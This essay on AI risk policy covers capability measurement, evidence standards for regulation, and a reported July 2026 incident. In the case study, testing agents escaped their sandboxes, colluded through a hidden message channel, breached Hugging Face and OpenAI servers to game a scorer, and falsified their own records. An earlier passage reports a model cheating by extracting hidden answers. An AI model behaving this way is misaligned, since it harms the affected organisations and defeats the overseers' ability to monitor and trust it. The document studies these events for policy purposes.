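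This correction matters most for break-ins, fraud and strange behaviour inside laboratories. An attack that killed thousands of people could hardly stay secret, although investigators might take a long time to discover that the attackers had used AI.

### What METR and Epoch measure

Capability tests can help the minister judge whether the hazard is constant or growing. The best known come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model can complete with a 50% success rate.

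According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays experts to do most of its software tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then has an AI model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people from 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

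*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The journalist Timothy B. Lee lists later results in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). GPT-4 could do tasks that took a programmer four minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could do ones that took twelve hours.

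The twelve-hour figure is very uncertain because METR had few tasks that were too hard for the model. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein warned on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it said that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

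Cheating can also distort test scores. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. A score can therefore be too high if testers count runs in which the model cheated, or too low if they throw out runs in which it could have succeeded honestly.

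METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's results on a new set of tests. These included much longer tasks and some that required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI, they considered none of the tests useful.

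The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many tests, so it is less likely to run out of hard questions all at once. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon matched that score, according to Zvi's weekly newsletter (*AI #195*). Fable 5.2 scored above the recent trend, though Epoch cautioned that this was only one data point.

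The 24-point gain since GPT-5 is hard to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, where each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. A higher score is good evidence that a model is better, but not of how much better. If he is right, a chart of scores can't show whether AI is accelerating, and no real measure works like the 0-to-100 scale in the threshold example.

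The blogger Scott Alexander has more faith in a single score. He cites research in which one general factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' results on very different tests. But the remaining variation can matter for a particular threat. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 170 on Epoch's mathematics tests and 164 on its software tests. A government worried about hacking should give more weight to the software score.

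### Tests compared with real work

Since September 2026, companies have published figures on what AI does in their own research. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. These figures suggest that the agents had a 50% horizon (the length of task they complete half the time) of perhaps two or three hours in real research, far below the twelve hours METR had measured for a model released eight months earlier. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

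Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such figures that influential forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do, and that the gap is growing. He is right about AI's current abilities, at least for OpenAI's research. But the success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, so progress does not seem to have stopped. Brookings wrote in July 2025 that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a human technician. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. A policy that relied on Brookings' assessment would have needed a new assessment within about a year.

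METR also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that share very uncertain. It also warned that the scores come from easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

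Even imperfect measurements can change the minister's forecast. Suppose she still can't choose between the constant hazard of 0.023 and the one that doubles every year. If she gives them even odds, her probability of a catastrophe in the next three years should be 25%, the average of 7% and 43%. Then she learns how much AI models improved in those quiet years, and judges that such progress was three times as likely if the hazard was doubling. The odds become three to one in favor of doubling, and her forecast rises to 34%. She is right to be more worried, even after three years without a catastrophe.

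The forecast in that example depends on her judgement that progress was three times as likely if the hazard was doubling as if it was not, but a model may improve at everything METR tests without becoming more dangerous. The laboratory trial in which AI gave beginners little measurable help should bring her forecast for biological weapons back down, because it tested something much closer to the harm than METR's tests do.

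### From a test score to harm

A dangerous ability leads to harm only if somebody has access to the model, intends to misuse it, can turn its answers into a working operation, and meets defences too weak to stop them. Epoch's experiment with the Firefox browser shows how a dangerous ability can exist without causing harm. GLM-5.3 built web pages that could read a visitor's files and send them to an attacker. The model is open, so access was no obstacle, but Epoch's researchers meant no harm and worked offline. A criminal would also have had to lure people to the pages before their browsers updated. The researchers' attempt to do the same with Google's Chrome browser failed, though Bogaart and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger model might change that.

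Because all four conditions have to hold, a rising score may change nothing for years. A change in one of the other conditions can also matter more than a new record score. For example, when a developer publishes the weights of a previously private model, the highest score stays the same, but thousands more people gain access to the ability.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Few of them penalize mistakes, and none involves other AI agents that compete or cooperate with the model. A hacker faces both difficulties, since one clumsy move may alert a security team that is trying to stop him. Witkin concludes that METR's chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or threaten lives. That conclusion is too strong for hacking, where gains on coding tests came several months before the first reports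 of AI doing much of an attack. A test that leaves out some of a job's difficulties can still give early warning that AI is getting better at the rest.

Governments would do better to track harm and capability together. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced new data on whether models' improved hacking ability was affecting people's lives. If models' scores on hacking tests keep rising for several years while attacks do not get worse, governments should conclude that attackers lack access, intent or skill, or that defences are working, and try to find out which.

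### How much evidence to wait for

The *International AI Safety Report*, which scientists wrote for governments after the Bletchley summit, says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". They may impose useless or harmful rules if they act on weak evidence, but waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's chart as a key reference for the report.

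The dilemma is most serious if danger grows quickly or begins at a threshold. It would be much less serious if AI's harms grew slowly and visibly enough for governments to respond to each one in time. Hacking has partly followed that pattern, since companies published warnings for two years as attackers' use of AI grew. Nobody yet knows whether harm from biological weapons would do the same.

In a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued that "highly committal" policies should have to meet a high standard of evidence. Their proposals included research on marginal risk and a plan that matches policies to different circumstances. In the journal *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and a larger group argued that policy should also help to produce evidence.

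Their standard makes sense for measures that are costly and hard to undo, such as banning a type of model. A government that adopts such a measure because of a 10% chance of danger will usually find that the danger was not there. The standard would look much worse if a serious harm arrived while researchers were still gathering evidence, and a measure it had ruled out would have prevented that harm.

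Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had studied the election deepfakes of 2024, are more sceptical of forecasting. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change society as earlier technologies did, which will take "decades" according to Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay (Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*). They hold that insurers can base prices on accident records but that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no such sound basis, as Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) explains. They would rather governments reduce uncertainty and build *resilience*, the ability of institutions to absorb a shock and recover whatever its cause. They think drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make matters worse.

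If they are right that no meaningful probability exists, quiet years can't have lowered it, so those years don't justify relaxing, just as the warnings didn't justify alarm. But their objection is weaker when the minister uses Bayes' rule to compare views. If someone predicted an election crisis with 80% confidence and the election was quiet, she can count that against their view without an insurer's records.

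Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions that can be used to test their view. The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that some of these predictions, about AI's ability to forecast events and persuade people, have already failed or soon will. Large changes to most people's work within a few years would be stronger evidence against their view, as would a disaster that spread too fast for resilient institutions to contain. METR's finding that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic counts somewhat against it, though rapid progress inside a laboratory is compatible with slow change outside. Kapoor welcomed METR's tests of judgement and was not surprised that the models did poorly.

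Casper and colleagues worry that demands for evidence can prevent governments from getting any. Companies hold much of the evidence and fund much of the research, and some harms are hard to measure. They compare some calls for more proof to the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation, and complain that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article had business ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong. Casper and colleagues also list Governor Newsom among those who demanded evidence, although he had rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting.

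Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules from process rules. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with AI, much as a food regulator might ban an ingredient. *Process* rules govern how developers work and what they must record, much as food companies must print nutrition facts on a packet. Ignorance about a danger can be a reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a reporting rule sooner, because the reports would reduce the ignorance. The paper lists fifteen goals for process rules, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. When it compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the EU had fully enacted nine of the goals. The United States had a governance institute and partial proposals on two others.

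A quiet record should affect bans and reporting rules differently. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a £100 billion disaster that either a ban or a reporting rule would prevent. Each is worth £100 million a year. The ban costs £80 million a year and the reporting rule costs £10 million. If a long quiet period halves the estimated chance of disaster, each is worth £50 million a year, so the government should drop the ban and keep the reporting rule. In practice a reporting rule would probably prevent fewer disasters than a ban, but this one would still be worth its cost if it prevented a quarter as many.

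Companies may object that even paperwork is a burden and that it leads to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this, and that legislators who go further because of the reports would be using evidence as they should. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act will test this argument. If officials collect safety plans and incident reports for several years and learn nothing that outsiders didn't already know, or if companies stop writing down their worries, the case for reporting rules will be much weaker.

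## Whether a warning incident restores urgency, tested on the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

A government that expects a warning before anything terrible happens can relax during a quiet period without ignoring the danger. It expects that AI will first do harm that people can survive, and that governments will then act. AI safety researchers call such an incident a *warning shot*.

Waiting for a warning shot is safe only if a survivable incident comes before any catastrophe, people recognise what it means, and they respond adequately in the time left. If each of these steps has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all three is about 51%.

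The forum essay *Preparing for a warning shot* says that early writers on AI risk often expected things to go from seeming fine to being lost quite quickly, with no warning. The essay considers this less likely now, partly because AI's abilities have turned out to be so uneven.

### What earlier disasters did to policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies *focusing events*, sudden disasters that draw public and official attention to a problem. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) reports that most of these events change which issues dominate debate in their field, and that interest groups often try to widen the issue or contain it.

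But attention doesn't always produce a law. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over rules for cleaning up spills. Birkland explains that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results because its effects were hard to see and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised.

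In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares used the response to Covid to argue that a warning incident would hardly lead governments to restrain AI. In 2021 he had urged people to campaign against gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, as practice for AI. The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and few economic interests supported the research, yet the campaigners achieved "approximately nothing". Soares thought AI would be harder to restrain because enormous economic interests favour going faster and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

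Others replied that governments had acted strongly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and had tracked asteroids and secured Soviet weapons without waiting for a disaster. One commenter thought the response depends on factors such as whether the harm is sudden and whether it threatens decision-makers personally. Another called Covid "just one example". Covid was also an ambiguous warning about gain-of-function research, because scientists and officials still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory. Trump did order a halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in May 2025, but that was more than five years after the pandemic began.

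Even when a crisis makes legislators willing to act, they may act on other problems. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, notes that the American parties now cooperate mostly in crises. After Covid and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, they agreed to spend $1.2 trillion on infrastructure and $280 billion on semiconductors and research. But the same Congress dropped a plan to spend $30 billion on preparing for the next pandemic, as one person noted in reply to Soares.

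### What the agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran AI agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to have no open internet access, and gave them a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

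Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another in a service they used to download software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to be working alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but about 700 of them went on to join an attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

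The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. People at first assumed that they had wanted to steal the answers, but within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. They had read a published paper about the test and believed that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the answer honestly. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in was unnecessary.

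Many agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task, while others refused. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that between three and six agents briefly considered telling a human, but none did. Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

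The three investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, had only six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI models to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts, and could not rule out that one of those models had misled them. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. But they took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and they said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

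Their investigation stopped at 13 July. Over the next six days, the agents attacked OpenAI itself and gained full control of a group of its research computers. The public account of that week comes from OpenAI, which had help from outside security advisers.

### How long the public waited to hear

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, five days after it began. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

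OpenAI took much longer to disclose the signs it had missed. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. The public learned of these warnings on 26 August, about three months after the first. OpenAI believes its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it was not using that system on these tests.

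Axios reported that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's announcement on 30 July covered breaches of three organisations in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). People outside Anthropic and the breached organisations may therefore have waited three months or more to hear of the earliest breach. People outside a company can't take warning from an incident it hasn't disclosed, and if Hugging Face had not noticed the intruders, the public might have learned of all these cases much later.

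### The response from July to December

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), in the Washington Examiner, linked the bill directly to the attack. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day.

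The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and only to incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test, and the model that did most of it was for OpenAI's internal use only. Legislators wrote the bill in two days and could easily have missed this.

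The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, might cover such a case. It would require audits and incident reports, and the commerce secretary could suspend even a company's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring. The bill grew out of a draft they released in June, before the attack. In August, another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems because of the Hugging Face attack, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

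Companies moved faster than Congress. By 18 August OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The attack was only part of the reason. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also worried about the hacking abilities of its unreleased Astra model. One person who replied to Soares in 2022 had suggested that a warning shot might lead AI companies to slow down without any change in policy, and this happened for a few weeks.

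Public alarm peaked in September, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic and other current and former employees of AI companies spoke out. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, warning that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme to assess AI systems. They wrote that the "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. But the speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess lasting until after the election, and Trump dismissed the warnings.

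On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. They can break these promises without legal penalty.

In November Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in an election where AI and data centres mattered to many voters. More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which will investigate AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond, according to Lau and colleagues. On 10 November Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine their most powerful models before release, the trade publication MeriTalk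 reported.

The table lists the main federal measures, including an executive order that Trump signed before the attack.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Main content | Status on 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's executive order | 2 June | Companies can give the government early access to new models | In force, but voluntary for companies |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Government could order a shutdown | In a House committee |
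| FRONTIER Act | By August | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Under revision |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September | Pause on advanced AI until a new safety agency exists | Not passed |
| White House accord | 29 September | Internal controls and outside auditors | Signed, but unenforceable |
| American AI Security Act | 10 November | Compulsory government review before release | In House committees |

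Nineteen weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Congress had passed no binding law on the safety of frontier models. The outgoing Congress had about a month left, and Lieu wanted it to pass his bill before then. But leaders of both parties were more interested in restricting exports of AI chips, an effort that had gained momentum from a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. The Senate had also voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that deals partly with the effect of data centres on electricity prices.

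Nineteen weeks is a short time for a legislature to act. Congress passed a law on oil spills about seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, even though legislators had been arguing over the subject for fourteen years.

### What caused each response

The attack can't explain Trump's executive order, which he signed on 2 June, more than a month earlier. He told agencies to design a system in which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. He ruled out using it to require licences or permission for new models.

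The order was most likely a response to the jump in hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute measured in April, when it tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. This fits the order's timing and its subject, the security of advanced AI. The administration also temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June, so it was evidently willing to intervene before any public disaster. But the timing doesn't prove that the test results caused the order. Officials may also have been reacting to real attacks, since Google had described hackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale" in May.

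If the tests did prompt the order, they led a president who opposed AI regulation to set up a voluntary system even though no one had died. Sceptics of capability testing might not have expected that much, but the system is still well short of a binding rule.

The attack's influence on the Kill Switch Act is much clearer than its influence on September's alarm. Sponsors introduced the bill soon after the attack, whereas the alarm more closely followed the employees' warnings. Solender reports that several bipartisan efforts began in the week after the employees spoke out, and that their warnings revived older bills. This was seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and Congress could have done the same in July.

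The effects of the attack and the resignation are hard to separate completely. The investigators' report came out on 26 August, less than two weeks before the resignation became news, and according to Platformer it renewed debate about slowing AI down. Legislators who heard Coxon's warning had therefore just read about hundreds of agents working together to cheat on a test. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants AI development to slow down, thinks the two events together did more than anything else to build support in Congress. The attack may have drawn more attention to Coxon, whose explanation on television of why it was frightening may have kept the attack in public view for longer.

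### Those who saw a panic

The technology commentator Andrew Sharp (2026) argued in *Some of All Fears* that everyone needed to "relax a bit". He found the attack interesting but called its consequences "exceptionally limited" and the reports about it too dramatic. He also denied that the agents' behaviour had emerged by itself. He distrusted AI leaders partly because of their record, and recalled that in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI had thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

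OpenAI's findings partly support him on the behaviour. During training the company had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating in similar ways, and it thinks they learned to communicate without permission because it had trained other agents to work in teams. This ordinary explanation isn't necessarily comforting, because other companies also reward agents for completing tasks and train them to cooperate, and may get the same result.

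He is right that the damage was small. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. But this was partly luck. The agents had gained administrator-level access to parts of two companies' systems, and did little harm with it mainly because they were trying to pass a test. They could have done far more damage with the same access if they had been pursuing another goal. People often relax after hearing of a near miss that did no damage, as the hurricane experiments showed.

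Another objection is that new laws are unnecessary. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that governments should regulate particular uses of AI, mostly under existing law, and that rushed regulation is bad. He notes that Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, also said that law enforcers can already charge companies that release dangerous products. The Kill Switch Act's possible gap illustrates his point about haste, and Alabama's attorney general used existing law to subpoena OpenAI in August. But prosecutors usually act after the harm has happened. OpenAI also published the details of the attack by choice, as Platformer notes, so the next company might disclose less.

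In August Sacks again accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to support rules that burden the largest companies and exempt smaller ones. Anthropic would still benefit if the rules slowed its closest rivals, but a bill's exemptions are public, so legislators can check his claim. Sacks then objected that a regulator would create long queues and help China, calling it a "DMV for AI" after the offices that issue American driving licences.

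### The three conditions after July

The Hugging Face attack was a survivable incident that came before any catastrophe. Nobody died, and the companies regained control. The GTG-1002 hacking campaign in 2025 may have been an earlier warning of a different kind. But one or two such cases don't guarantee that a survivable incident will precede every catastrophe. For example, the first successful attack with an AI-designed virus might be catastrophic.

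In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra doubts that even the next rogue agents will give such a clear warning. Cotra was one of the investigators but was giving her personal view. The July agents focused on fooling an automated scorer and did not try very hard to hide from people. She thinks they could easily have hidden if they had wanted to, and that more capable agents could cover their tracks better.

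*Only some people recognised the warning.* OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and Hawley, Blumenthal and Lieu treated it as one, but OpenAI's staff had missed the earlier signs and Trump was not persuaded. The writer Gwern had predicted this kind of disagreement after the Bing Chat episode of 2023. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes his remark that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible has happened yet, so people can disagree about whether an incident is a warning or a minor bug.

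That essay adds that a warning mostly persuades people who have already thought about what it would mean. The reaction in Washington largely fits this. Many of the people who responded most strongly, including Amodei, Hawley and Blumenthal, had been worried for years. Cruz, who was working on a safety bill by September, may be an exception.

Even an attack this strange could be interpreted in more than one way. Before it happened, one answer to the forum question *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* was that an adequate warning would involve a model clearly subverting security in a way that only an escape attempt could explain. The July agents did subvert security, but an attempt to cheat on a test explains most of what they did.

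*The response was real but limited.* Companies tightened their security and legislators wrote bills, so Soares's prediction that a warning would change little looks too strong for companies and congressional attention. It had held up for binding federal law until December. The new Congress may change that, but Trump can veto its bills. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 259 and 56, so even if united, they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Wiblin guesses that an override would take another incident at least as shocking as the last, and he urges people to draft good laws now, while they have time to think.

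The hardest part to judge is how much time remains. Cotra wrote in late August that within six months, AI agents would probably be able to keep secret copies of themselves running on an AI company's computers. If she is right, the Congress that meets in January 2027 will have about eight weeks before that becomes possible. If Sharp is right, it could take years. Outside investigators could help settle this by giving newer agents similarly impossible tasks on computers that really are cut off from the internet, and checking whether the agents try to hide from the people watching them.
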